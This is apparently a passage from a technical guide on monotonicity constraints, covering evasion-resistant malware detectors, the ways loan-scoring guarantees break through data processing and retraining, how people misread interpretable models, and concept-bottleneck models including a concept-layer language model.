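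The researchers then chose 40 features that are hard for an attacker to lower. With these, the monotone trees kept every alarm, but their AUC was 0.762. Unconstrained trees using the same 40 features had an AUC of 0.923 and kept 99% of their alarms, so most of the lost accuracy came from the monotonicity constraints rather than from having fewer features. The 99% is not a guarantee, and it was measured against attacks that had only 60 seconds per file.

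### Choosing features that attackers can change in only one direction

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, went through 13 categories of features for Windows programs and asked which changes would be cheap for an attacker. They kept eight categories, some after changing how they recorded the features:

- A program can easily import an extra library, but removing one that it uses may break it. Importing a library therefore counts as a feature that can only rise.
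- Removing a trusted company's digital signature is easy, but obtaining one is hard. The feature is 1 when the signature is missing, so the easy change raises it.
- An attacker can switch between packers, which are tools that hide a program's contents. One feature per packer would let one value fall as another rose, so a single feature records whether the program uses any packer.

They dropped features that an attacker can change freely, such as the internet addresses a program contacts.

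The researchers trained boosted trees on scans made before a given date and tested them on the scans that came next, repeating this for five dates in 2013 and 2014. On average, the monotone model detected 61.9% of malware and an ordinary model 74.6%, both with false alarms on about 1% of harmless files. Incer and colleagues call this difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. It reflects both the monotone constraint and the loss of some features, because the ordinary model also used features they had removed from the monotone one. They did not test an unconstrained model on the reduced features.

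A detector can recover most of the lost detections by raising an alarm if either the monotone model or a non-monotone one does. One such combination detected 73% of the malware with about 1% false alarms. The monotone model alone caught 56%, and the changes covered by the guarantee can't hide those files. The 17% caught only by the other model remained open to evasion.

Microsoft deployed monotone models in its Defender antivirus in late 2018, following this research. It runs them alongside ordinary models because the monotone ones detect less malware overall. Microsoft reported that, on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one monotone model blocked malware that no other model caught. A further model combines the results of all the models and makes the decision. The guarantee carries over to that decision only if the combining model preserves it, for example by always acting on an alarm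 from a monotone model.

Microsoft's models also ignore digital signatures, because attackers have obtained trusted certificates, often by impersonating real businesses. Incer and colleagues had made a narrower assumption, that malware authors could not get a signature from the well-known companies on their list. Their proof still depends on that assumption, which could become false without any change to the model.

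*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same approach to logs of what a program does while running. A new log line can't lower the estimated probability that the program is malicious, so harmless activity can't cancel an earlier alarm.

### Rules for features that attackers can change freely

Dropping every feature that attackers can change in both directions loses useful information. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) keeps such features but limits their influence. It uses five kinds of rule, shown here for a detector of Twitter spam accounts. A cheap feature, such as the number of tweets, is one that a spammer can easily set to any value.

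| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Having more followers, which are expensive to buy, never raises the spam score |
| Stability | Changing one cheap feature moves the score by at most 8 |
| High confidence | If the predicted probability of spam is at least 98%, changing one cheap feature can't clear the account |
| Redundancy | At that confidence, changing cheap features from only one group, such as the two that count tweets, can't clear the account |
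| Small neighbourhood | Changing every feature by up to 10% of its standard deviation moves the score by at most 5 |

How much protection a rule gives depends on the numbers in it. If the score is in log-odds, a change of 8 can take the probability from 98.2% to 1.8%, so this stability rule permits an almost complete reversal. The high-confidence rule is much stricter for accounts that the model classifies with high confidence.

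All five rules are global, meaning they hold for every input. Earlier work proved local rules, which cover individual test files but not new ones. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) considered limited insertions and deletions in PDF documents. They proved that, on average over three rules, 92% of their malicious test files would still be detected after any such change.

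The 2021 method enforces the global rules by turning each counterexample that a solver finds into a constraint on further training. It stops when no counterexamples remain or when the constraints cannot all be satisfied together.

With all five rules, the model caught 81.6% of spam accounts with 2.4% false alarms, compared with 87.0% and 2.3% for ordinary boosted trees. Training typically took 29 hours instead of a minute. With four of the rules, a detector of websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency on visitors' computers still caught every malicious test site, but its false alarms rose from 0.3% to 3.2%.

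### Learning the features and the classifier together

Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse to their first result. If no permitted change can cancel a detector's alarms, the detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitably processed features, whatever its original design.

This can be shown by using the detector's decision as the only feature, with 1 for an alarm and 0 for no alarm. Permitted changes can't turn a 1 into a 0, so they never lower this feature, and a classifier that repeats it is monotone. The published proof uses the detector's score instead, which works only if permitted changes never lower the score. But the paper's definition of robustness lets the score fall as long as it stays above the threshold.

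Every robust design is therefore monotone underneath, so a developer can't avoid the restriction without losing robustness. But this construction starts from a robust detector, so it doesn't help find good features.

The researchers' ERDALT method learns the features from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker can replace one system call with an equivalent one. If a file has five calls of the first kind and none of the second, one replacement changes the counts to four and one. The first count falls, which violates the first condition, but the sum of the two counts stays at five. ERDALT looks for weighted sums of the original features that do not decrease in any of the example attacks, and trains a monotone neural network on those sums.

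If training finds such sums, the guarantee covers any sequence of the known changes, since the effects on a weighted sum add up. It also assumes that each change alters the original features by the same amount in every file. These are the results on the EMBER features:

| Model | AUC | Files still detected after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.916 | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | 0.874 | 71.5% |
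| Learned sums with an ordinary network | 0.943 | 91.0% |
| Learned sums with a monotone network (ERDALT) | 0.930 | 96.0% |

The monotonicity constraint made the network easier to evade when it used the original features, but harder when it used the learned ones. ERDALT still has no guarantee against attacks unlike its 1,033 training examples, and some attacks in the test succeeded. Boosted trees trained directly on examples of attacks also have no guarantee, but they resisted about as many attacks as ERDALT and had a higher AUC, 0.976.

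### Keeping the strongest evidence in a file

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents MalSets, a detector that satisfies the first condition without hand-chosen features. MalSets treats an Android app as a set of strings, such as the permissions the app requests and the functions it calls. A text encoder and a small neural network convert each string into 200 numbers. For each of the 200 positions, the model keeps only the highest value across all strings (max-pooling).

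Suppose one suspicious string has a value of 0.9 at some position and three ordinary strings each have 0.1. The average is 0.3, and adding six more ordinary strings reduces it to 0.18, but the maximum stays at 0.9. New strings can raise a maximum but never lower it, so the first condition holds. The final score is a weighted sum of the 200 maxima with no negative weights, so the second condition holds too.

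The network that processes the strings can have weights of either sign, because it handles each string separately, so adding one can't change the values of the others. An ordinary neural network on the same kind of data needs non-negative weights in every layer. When Herzog and colleagues constrained only its output layer, the strongest attack still succeeded every time.

They used 224,965 apps from the Google Play store, about a tenth of which were malware according to antivirus products. They trained each model on apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and measured its F1 score over 30 months from July 2022. F1 combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If both are 38%, F1 is 38.

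| Model | F1 without constraints | F1 with constraints | Relative loss | Detected malware that evaded the unconstrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% | 100% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% | 100% |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% | 100% |
| Max-pooling | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% | 96.5% |

The last column shows results for the strongest attack, which had full knowledge of the model. No attack evaded any of the constrained models, as the proof requires. The constrained max-pooling model, MalSets, even had a slightly higher F1 than the unconstrained boosted trees.

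Part of the model's advantage comes from using every string, while the other models used a fixed list of 10,000. When Herzog and colleagues limited it to the same list, its F1 was 35.0, still well above the scores of the other constrained models. Using every string also matters for unseen inputs, because 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had never appeared in the training year. The guarantee covers these strings too, although the model's estimate of how suspicious they are may be wrong.

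Adding up the values instead of taking the highest would also satisfy the first condition, as long as none are negative. But many harmless strings can then add up to a high score, which is a problem when the number of strings in an app ranges from 0 to 36,265. The version that added up the values had an F1 of 36.3.

Whether the constraint helps overall depends on how many attackers adapt. In another test, an attacker modified all the malware, and the modified apps also entered the monthly updates. The F1 of the unconstrained max-pooling model fell from 48.1 to 36.7, or to 30.3 when the attacker also tried to keep the modified apps from being selected for labelling. The F1 of MalSets stayed at 38.4, which was about 10 points lower than the unconstrained model's without attacks and between 2 and 8 points higher with them.

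### Why ignoring benign evidence costs accuracy

Suppose a malicious app can read contacts and send text messages. A legitimate messaging app can do both and also contains a well-known company's software library. An ordinary classifier can treat the library as a sign that the app is safe, but a monotone one is built not to, because the malware's author could add the same library. The legitimate app has every feature of the malicious one, so the monotone classifier must rate it at least as suspicious, which means the detector has to either miss the malware or flag the legitimate app too.

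Herzog and colleagues report that this conflict affects 32% of malware when the detector uses 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000 and 3% with all strings. More detailed features help because they are more likely to include something that the malicious app has and the legitimate one lacks. However, using all strings instead of 100,000 did not improve F1, so these conflicts can't explain the whole loss.

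### Changes outside the guarantee

The proof covers only additions. An attacker who removes or disguises the suspicious parts of a file can lower its feature values, which may lower its score. Herzog and colleagues exclude such changes, and ERDALT covers replacements only if they resemble its examples. The proof also holds only if the extractor keeps reporting everything it found before the addition. An extractor with a size limit, for example, may not do this. The next section covers failures of this kind.

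Attackers may also tamper with the training data. A model trained on such data is still monotone, but it may score malicious files below the threshold even before an attacker modifies them. The guarantee helps only with files that the detector already flags.

New malware causes the same problem without any tampering. Incer and colleagues' monotone model from February 2014 detected 57% of malware in the scans that immediately followed, but only 33% in scans from June. The ordinary model fell from 69% to 45%. Regular retraining helps, but the guarantee applies only to comparisons between files scored by the same model. After an update, an unchanged file that used to trigger an alarm may no longer do so.

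## Features, data processing and human readers as sources of failure

A monotone malware classifier offers little protection if added content can lower its features, and lending systems can fail in a similar way. A proof about a loan model covers only how the model maps features to a score. Other software turns the applicant's form into features and the score into a decision, and a person may read the result. The guarantee can be lost at any of these steps, even if the model satisfies all its constraints.

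### Real actions change several features at once

Suppose a lender's risk score never falls when an applicant uses a larger share of their available credit or has opened more accounts recently. An applicant who owes $3,000 on cards with a total limit of $6,000 opens another card with a limit of $4,000. The share of credit used drops from 50% to 30%, which lowers the score by 0.3, but the new account adds 0.5, so the score rises by 0.2. If the score was −1.0 before, the predicted probability of default rises from 26.9% to 31.0%.

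Both constraints still hold, but each applies to a change in one feature with the others held fixed, and opening a card changes two. Monotonicity determines the direction of the score change only if none of the feature changes pushes the score the other way, as when the applicant repays $1,000 and nothing else changes.

The higher score may be correct, since people who open new accounts may default more often. A lender that wants to promise that a new card never raises the score needs a separate rule about opening a card, and that rule is very restrictive for an additive model. Someone with no card debt uses 0% of their credit before and after opening the card, so the new limit can't lower their score. The promise holds for them only if the recent account adds nothing to the score, so the curve for recent accounts has to be flat for everyone.

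Overlapping features also make curves easy to misread. Suppose the records contain total income and one-off bonuses, and default depends only on regular salary, which is total income minus bonuses. An accurate model lowers the risk score as total income rises and raises it as bonuses rise, because a larger bonus within the same total means a smaller salary. When an applicant receives a bonus, both features rise and the effects cancel. But someone who sees only the bonus curve might conclude that bonuses are a bad sign. If the developer then required that bonuses never raise the score, the curve would probably become flat, and the model would treat bonuses as salary.

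This is called suppression because the bonus feature helps by removing irrelevant variation from total income. Unlike concurvity, it can occur even when the data determine every curve precisely. *Correcting Misinterpretations of Additive Models* (Clark et al., 2025) reports suppression effects in the COMPAS data and in hospital records that would mislead people who read additive models in the usual way.

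### Blank fields and derived features

Suppose the lender adds income to the loan model, with a curve that contributes 0.8 at $15,000 and 0 at the median income of $45,000. If an applicant leaves the income field blank, the software fills in the median. An applicant who earns $15,000 and would score −0.5 (37.8%) can therefore score −1.3 (21.4%) by leaving the field blank. The model is monotone in income, but that rule doesn't cover comparisons between a stated income and a blank.

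Some boosted-tree libraries accept missing values directly. At each split on income, XGBoost sends missing values down whichever branch fitted the training data better. If the trees are monotone in income, a missing value can't score worse than the lowest possible income, so the lowest earners never get a worse score by withholding their income and may get a better one.

Replacing a missing income with the worst value in the domain removes the incentive to leave the field blank, but it penalizes people who can't document their income for innocent reasons. The lender could instead refuse to score incomplete applications.

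The debt-to-income ratio is a derived feature, and it can reverse the direction in which income affects the score. A self-employed applicant with debt payments of $10,000 a year has a ratio of 200% if the business earns $5,000 and −200% if it loses $5,000. The negative ratio looks better than having no debt. If the curve stays level outside the domain, it contributes 1.5 to the score after the profit and −1.0 after the loss. The score never falls as the ratio rises, but here the higher income raises it by 2.5.

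Features computed by subtracting one feature from another can cause reversals too. Suppose a model adds 0.2 for each late payment, in line with its constraint. The software also subtracts recent late payments from the total to get the number of older ones. This new feature is unconstrained, and the model learned to subtract 0.3 for each older late payment. If the lender discovers one more old late payment, both features rise by one and the score changes by 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1.

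DataRobot's *Constraints (monotonic)*, a guide to a commercial modelling platform, rules out constrained training for boosted trees that search for differences or ratios, because these searches tend to change the relationship between a feature and the prediction.

*Monotonicity Constraints*, from the documentation of H2O's Driverless AI, explains that users can enforce monotonicity in the fitted model, in the feature engineering or in both. For monotone feature engineering, users have to turn off features built from several others, stop the software from converting numbers into categories, and allow only monotone transformations of numeric features. Categories have no order, so once a count of late payments becomes "none", "one or two" and "three or more", a model can assign them any three values.

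### Offsets, calibration and ranking

Applying the same increasing function to everyone's score, such as the conversion from log-odds to probability, keeps the guarantee, but many systems process scores in more complicated ways.

Boosted trees can obey a monotone constraint while the final predictions violate it, because the software may add another number, called an offset, to the trees' output. A lender might train a new model to correct an older score and add the two. If one more late payment raises the correction by 0.2, as the constraint requires, but lowers the old score by 0.5 for some applicant, the total falls by 0.3. DataRobot warns of this problem in time series projects, where the offset can be a simple baseline forecast.

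A system can also contain several models, such as one for each cluster of similar time series. According to DataRobot, monotonicity then holds only within each cluster.

Calibrating groups separately can create the same problem. Calibration adjusts predicted probabilities to match observed default rates. Suppose a lender uses one calibration curve for applicants with less than two years in their job and another for everyone else. An applicant just short of two years has a raw prediction of 20%, which calibration lowers to 18%. A few weeks later, the applicant has passed two years and the raw prediction is 19%, but the other group's curve raises it to 24%. Both curves are increasing, and both may be accurate on average, but the jump at two years breaks the rule that more time in a job never raises the predicted risk. The lender can avoid this by not using a constrained feature to define the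 groups.

Rankings also depend on the other applicants. Suppose a bank approves the 100 applicants with the lowest risk scores each month. Someone whose score improves from −1.0 in May to −1.2 in June can still drop from 95th place to 110th if the other applicants in June are stronger. Monotonicity guarantees only that improving a feature can't worsen the applicant's place among the same competitors.

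### Retraining a monotone model

An applicant whose record improves can get a worse score after a model is retrained, even if the old and new versions are both monotone. In the spline example, three late payments add 1.5 to the score. Suppose the applicant's oldest late payment drops off the record, leaving two, and the lender then retrains the model. The new curve adds 1.7 for two late payments and 1.9 for three. Neither curve ever falls, but the applicant's late payments now add 1.7 to the score instead of 1.5.

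The new model can guarantee that nobody who improves or stays the same gets a worse (higher) score only if it scores every possible applicant no higher than the old model did. Lenders could not keep retraining under this rule, because they could never raise a prediction that had proved too low.

Measuring the change is more practical. For additive models, Wei and colleagues' calculation of the maximum deviation also gives the largest score increase possible for an unchanged applicant. During a transition period, the lender could also use the lower of the old and new scores. This lower score is monotone if both versions are, and it never exceeds the old score, but it will underestimate the risk of some applicants.

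Retraining can change a model's curves without affecting its accuracy much. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that additive models with similar predictive performance can have very different curves.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) measured this kind of instability in models that can give a feature different curves under different conditions. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. The researchers refitted the models on five overlapping samples from each of 24 datasets. All five versions used the same conditions for 71% of the 376 features.

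The constraints can also change. Driverless AI can automatically set the direction of each constraint from the correlation between the feature and the outcome. By default, it enforces a constraint only if the correlation is stronger than 0.1. A feature with a correlation of 0.12 one year and 0.08 the next would lose its constraint unless someone had set it by hand.

### Testing everything from the form to the decision

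DataRobot recommends checking constrained features with a partial dependence plot, which shows the average prediction at each value of a feature. This average can hide reversals. Suppose some step in the system causes an extra late payment to raise the score by 0.4 for half of the applicants and lower it by 0.1 for the other half. The average still rises by 0.15. Tests should therefore change the feature for individual applicants and compare each applicant's scores before and after.

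Testing the final output can also reveal faults that aren't visible in the model. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models, including two EBMs, on records of stroke patients. They made 24 faulty copies by altering the output after the model had computed it, for example by reversing the effect of a known risk factor. Reading the original EBMs' curves would not have revealed these faults.

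The AI model GPT-6 Astra audited each copy three times by submitting inputs and looking at the predictions. It found the planted fault in 69 of 72 audits. A script written to look for these types of fault found all 24 planted faults. The AI also reported many other problems, but 60% of the 1,089 reports that a program could check failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real patterns that were too small to count as problems, but 15% of the 1,089 described something the program could not find in the model. A lender that knows which faults to look for should therefore start with a script.

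For the failures described above, a script could run these tests on the whole system:

- Change one field on the form at a time, let the software recompute every feature, and compare the final decisions.
- List common actions, such as opening a card or changing jobs, and change all the affected fields together.
- Leave each optional field blank and check whether anyone gains.
- Enter zero and negative values for every number that the software divides by.
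- Move applicants across each boundary between groups, clusters or calibration curves.
- If the decision depends on a ranking, keep one applicant fixed and change the others.
- After retraining, find the largest increase for an unchanged applicant and check that every constraint still has the intended direction.

### Can people predict a simple model?

A lender may expect staff to notice errors that the tests miss, especially if the model is simple enough to read. Researchers often measure how well people understand a model by asking them to simulate it. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes two such tasks. In forward simulation, a person estimates the model's prediction for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they change a feature to obtain a different prediction.

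*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four randomized experiments with 3,800 participants in total, two of which used forward simulation. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. The predictions for ordinary apartments were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

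In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output best, and those who saw all eight weights of the eight-feature model did worst. But people did not follow the two-feature model with visible weights more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden weights, although on ordinary apartments they would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions.

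### Noticing a clear model's mistakes

The model in these experiments added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. To exploit this weakness, the researchers designed an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price, making it unreasonably high. An additive model can be badly wrong on new combinations like this one.

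Participants shown the weights corrected this price less than those shown only the prediction. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices closer to the US median, found the same difference. In a third, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before learning about the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in a fourth experiment with 800 people, but a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed it again.

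Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the displayed weights distracted people from the apartment itself. The warning's effect supports this explanation. However, the participants were members of the public, and experienced loan officers might behave differently.

The researchers designed the unusual apartments after seeing how heavily the model weighted bathrooms. A developer can likewise inspect a model in advance to find inputs it will handle badly. The experiments instead tested whether people notice such an input among a series of ordinary ones. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate before showing them the model's, and hiding the model's details until someone requests them.

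In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), showing people the curves of an additive model also did not significantly increase the share who chose to use it. The 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals with the help of a model whose average error was about 80 bikes, and those who saw its curves made only slightly smaller errors. Letting people adjust the model's predictions did make them more willing to use it. The effects of weather and time of day on cycling are fairly obvious, so the curves may have added little to what people already knew.

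### Misreading the curves

Data scientists make mistakes with these plots too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 of them a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, along with plots from either an additive model or SHAP. The researchers had planted several faults in the data, such as replacing the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38, as careless handling of missing values might do.

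This produced a sharp spike at age 38, but only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One accepted it because "the explanation clearly shows it". Only three participants noticed that two features contained the same information about education. On average, participants identified 2.5 of six issues, but rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. A monotonicity constraint could have made the age fault harder to see, because it would have turned the spike into a step.

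In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, those using the additive model read the plots more accurately than those using SHAP. But across both tools, only 1.9% could accurately explain the score axis on plots of single features, and 48% did not understand it at all. Many thought the axis showed the model's prediction or the actual outcome.

Kaur and colleagues rearranged the feature names for 97 of the participants so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but did not rate it significantly less ready for deployment. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment. Those with more machine learning experience tended to give lower ratings.

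The log-odds scale causes further difficulty because, as in the loan model, the same contribution changes different people's probabilities by different amounts. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) showed 36 AI researchers and practitioners the weights of small models and asked how a change in one feature would affect the prediction. Most got the direction of the change right, but few got its size right. The study also used versions that replaced the conversion to probability with a straight line between 0 and 1, so that each weight showed a change in percentage points. With these versions, the share of correct answers about size was an estimated 23 to 50 percentage points higher.

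The straight-line version barely changed how well the models ranked people, but it turns any risk below about 7% into 0% and any risk above about 93% into 100%. On the Lending Club data, this affected about 80% of some models' predictions. A lender that needs to distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk can't use it. The clerk who adds up the loan model's curves therefore needs a table to convert the total score into a probability.

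Interaction terms make plots even harder to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* includes a study in which 25 people answered questions about how the hour affects predicted bicycle rentals. They got 54% right with separate curves for different conditions and 34% right with a main curve and heatmaps of the pairwise terms. All participants saw the two kinds of plot in the same order, so practice may explain some of the difference. Participants with more machine learning expertise did no better than the others with the heatmaps.

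To see whether a model with pairwise terms is monotone in the hour, a reader would have to compare the hour's curve with every row of every heatmap that includes the hour. The bicycle model had seven such heatmaps. The researchers used a program to check its predictions and found that they fell every hour from 6 pm to 11 pm on 97% of working days but only 78% of days off. A developer who wants people to rely on a monotonicity rule should therefore prove it and tell them it holds, rather than expect them to see it in the plots.

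## Applying the constraints to features learned by a neural network

A monotonicity constraint requires a feature, such as the number of late payments, whose increase should move the score in a known direction. An image model's inputs are pixel brightness values, and developers have no reason to require that a score never fall when one particular pixel gets brighter. Replacing one word with another in a text doesn't increase anything, so the constraint can't apply directly to words either. Before developers can apply shape constraints to images or text, a neural network has to estimate, from the raw input, quantities that should raise or lower the score.

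### A concept layer between the photograph and the score

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The concept estimator, a neural network, estimates the values of several named concepts from the raw input. The scoring function then computes the output from those values alone. It can be linear, additive or monotone, and the earlier methods for building such functions all apply.

Suppose a lender wants to predict from a photograph whether a house will soon need major repairs. The estimator gives the photograph a value between 0 and 1 for roof damage and another for damp, and the score in log-odds is:

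score = −2 + 3 × roof damage + 1.5 × damp

With values of 0.6 and 0.2, a house scores 0.1, which is a predicted risk of 52.5%. Someone then edits the photograph to remove a dozen more tiles. The estimator misclassifies the dark gap as a shadow and lowers its roof damage value from 0.6 to 0.4, so the score falls to −0.5, or 37.8%. The predicted risk falls even though the roof looks worse and the scoring function is monotone for every pair of concept values.

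The rule does cover a change in the concept value itself. If an inspector visits the house and corrects the roof damage value from 0.4 to 0.8, the score must rise. Here it rises to 0.7, which corresponds to a probability of 66.8%. A weaker guarantee holds for raw images. Because both concept values lie between 0 and 1, every possible image, even random noise, gets a probability between 11.9% and 92.4%.

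Monotone malware detectors have the same two-part structure, but their guarantee extends to the raw file because adding content is a precisely defined operation, and a developer can choose features whose values never fall when content is added. Nobody can specify every change to an image's pixels that counts as more roof damage, so nobody can prove that the estimator responds correctly to all of them.

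### Concept values that carry other information

Leakage occurs when a concept value contains information about something other than the concept. Suppose houses near rivers need more repairs, and the lender trains the estimator and the scoring function together to predict repairs. The estimator might learn to give these values for roof damage:

| | Sound roof | Damaged roof |
|---|---|---|
| Far from a river | 0.1 | 0.7 |
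| Near a river | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If the lender counts any estimate above 0.5 as damage, the estimator is always right. But a river in the photograph raises the estimate by 0.2 and therefore the score by 0.6. For a sound roof near a river, the roof-damage term contributes 0.9 to the score, and two-thirds of that comes from the river.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a concept labeled "sports" that also encodes gender. The concept's stated contribution can still predict exactly what happens when someone changes its value, even though the label is incomplete. An additive or monotone scoring function doesn't prevent incomplete labels, because its guarantee applies to the numbers it receives, regardless of what they represent.

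To look for leakage, the lender can check whether the roof damage value still predicts how close a house is to a river when roof condition is held fixed. It can also reduce leakage by training the scoring function on concept labels assigned by people instead of the estimator's output, as Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) do for their language models in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. Training then doesn't reward the estimator for encoding closeness to a river in the decimals of the roof damage value. However, the estimator may still misjudge roofs more often near rivers, and those errors would affect the score.

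### Concept values in the wrong order

For a monotone scoring function, the order of the concept values matters more than their accuracy. If three roofs have true damage values of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, estimates of 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 are all within 0.02 of the truth but rank the roofs in reverse order.

Barbiero and colleagues tested this with simulated concept scores. An ordinary network trained to match the scores had the lowest average error but put the most pairs in the wrong order. Adding a penalty for wrongly ordered pairs reduced their number, and a model designed to preserve the order had the fewest. A low error on concept labels is therefore weak evidence that the estimator ranks inputs correctly.

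They also tested three vision-language models, which process images and text together. Developers often use such models to label concepts because human labels are expensive. The researchers made increasingly red copies of an image of a handwritten digit, then checked whether the models ranked the copies correctly. All three made many mistakes. For two of them, Moondream2 and Qwen2, the order of the images could change the answer.

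The researchers corrected Moondream2's ranking without retraining it. They matched each test image to the most similar of several reference images, already sorted by redness, and ranked the test images by their matches. This gave the correct order for every pair, so the model's internal representation contained the information needed to rank the images, even where its answers were wrong. But redness in copies of a single image is a very simple concept, so the result is only weak evidence that the method would work for roof damage in photographs of different houses.

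The order-preserving design finds a direction in the network's internal representation such that, when a person has ranked two images, the higher-ranked one lies further along it. Barbiero and colleagues prove that this works for the ranked training pairs if the differences between the paired images' representations are linearly independent. That condition fails if a developer includes all three pairs from three ranked images, because one difference is the sum of the other two. The developer can avoid this by pairing only images that are next to each other in the ranking, and the order of the other pairs then follows. The lender needs a guarantee for new images, which the proof doesn't cover.

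### A rule enforced at one point and a rule built in

The *Standard Interpretable Model* is a general method for turning a user's requirements into constraints on a model. For a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, Barbiero and colleagues propose three requirements:

- A concept's value rises whenever the user would agree that the concept has increased.
- The output depends on the raw input only through the concepts.
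- The function from concepts to output belongs to a family that the user can follow, such as linear functions.

A developer can add a penalty to the training loss for breaking a requirement, or choose an architecture that can't break it. The researchers compared these options for the second requirement, that the output depend only on the concept, using a small problem with two inputs, one concept, one output and four training examples. Under this requirement, any change in the inputs that leaves the concept value the same must also leave the output the same, so the gradients of the output and the concept must lie along the same line at every point.

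They trained one network without constraints, one with a penalty for misaligned gradients at the single point (0.7, 0.8), and one with the constraint built in, which computed the output from the concept value alone. After about 1,000 passes through the training data, the penalized network's gradients at that point were aligned about as well as those of the network with the built-in constraint. The alignment extended to nearby inputs but not across the whole input space. The unconstrained network's gradients were misaligned almost everywhere.

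By the chain rule, the built-in version satisfied the requirement at every input, including inputs far from the training data. If the output is g(c), where c is the concept value, its gradient is the slope of g multiplied by the gradient of c, so the two gradients lie along the same line.

This experiment illustrates the difference between the methods but doesn't measure how large it usually is. A penalty at one point is unlikely to work far from that point. Developers normally penalize violations at many sampled points, but the COMPAS network still violated its monotonicity constraint between them.

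The built-in guarantee also doesn't ensure that a feature's meaning matches its name, which was the first requirement. A model can be built so that its output depends only on a value called "roof damage" even if that value mostly reflects the weather. Barbiero and colleagues compare dozens of interpretable models and find none whose architecture determines what its concepts mean. Developers either assume that the inputs already have the right meaning, encourage it during training or correct it afterwards.

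### Language models with concept layers

Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, is a language model with eight billion parameters and a concept layer that was part of its training from the start. For each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, it computes:

token score = sum of the concepts' contributions + residual

The last step of the model is additive, with learned concepts as its features and a residual for the part of the score that no concept accounts for. The model has about 33,000 labelled concepts and another 101,000 learned without labels.

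No list of concepts existed for text on this scale, so Guide Labs had an AI model tag 44 million short passages, grouped the tags into concepts and trained another model to label the rest of the training text. In its quality checks, a label counted as correct if it scored at least 2 out of 5 for relevance, meaning the concept was at least minimally present. A passage labelled "sports" may therefore mention sport only in passing.

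The residual also contributes to predictions, so Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* goes too far in describing the concept layer as forcing every prediction through human-interpretable concepts. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that the concept module provides over 84% of the contribution to tokens on held-out text, but this is an average, and the residual could still decide the outcome for an unusual prompt. For example, if the concepts favour one word by 3 points and the residual favours another by 4, the model prefers the second word.

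The sum-of-maxima calculation could give worst-case token scores for such a model, but only if the developer limits both the concept values and the residual. A limit on one token's score would still not limit its probability, which also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Suppose "goal" and "match" are the only candidates and have equal scores. A concept that adds 1 to the score for "goal" and 2 to the score for "match" lowers the probability of "goal" from 50% to 26.9%. Constraining a token's score to increase with a concept therefore doesn't guarantee that its probability will increase. The loan model avoids this problem because it has only two outcomes and a single score.

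The concept layer seems to reduce performance only slightly. Guide Labs trained models with and without it across a thousandfold range of training compute, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that the gap in loss was small and did not grow with scale. On average, Steerling-8B's benchmark performance was within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

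Barbiero and colleagues examined which concepts Steerling-8B's predictions depend on. About 500 of the labelled concepts accounted for nearly all the measured dependence, but the researchers had removed the unlabelled concepts first, so the result doesn't show how much those matter. Five hundred is also far too many for a person to check for every word. Keeping only the 16 most active concepts made the output depend on exactly those 16, but it made the model's predictions worse.

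### How much of the prediction bypasses the concepts

Barbiero and colleagues compared designs directly by training four small language models with concept layers and one ordinary model on simple stories. The models had 4 to 10 million parameters, and the concept layers used 623 concepts. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The last column shows how much changing a concept value affected the next token, relative to the model that used only concepts.

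| Design | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | More than 10 times the ordinary model's | 1 |
| Unrestricted residual | Within a small factor of the ordinary model's | About a third |
| Steerling-like | Within a small factor of the ordinary model's | Weakest of the four |
| Isolated residual | Lowest of the four | About two-thirds |

The Steerling-like result is not fully comparable, because that design changes a concept by adding it to an early layer, and the rest of the network then processes the change. In Steerling-8B too, the additive formula gives the exact effect of changing a term in the last step, but not the effect of an edit made earlier in the network.

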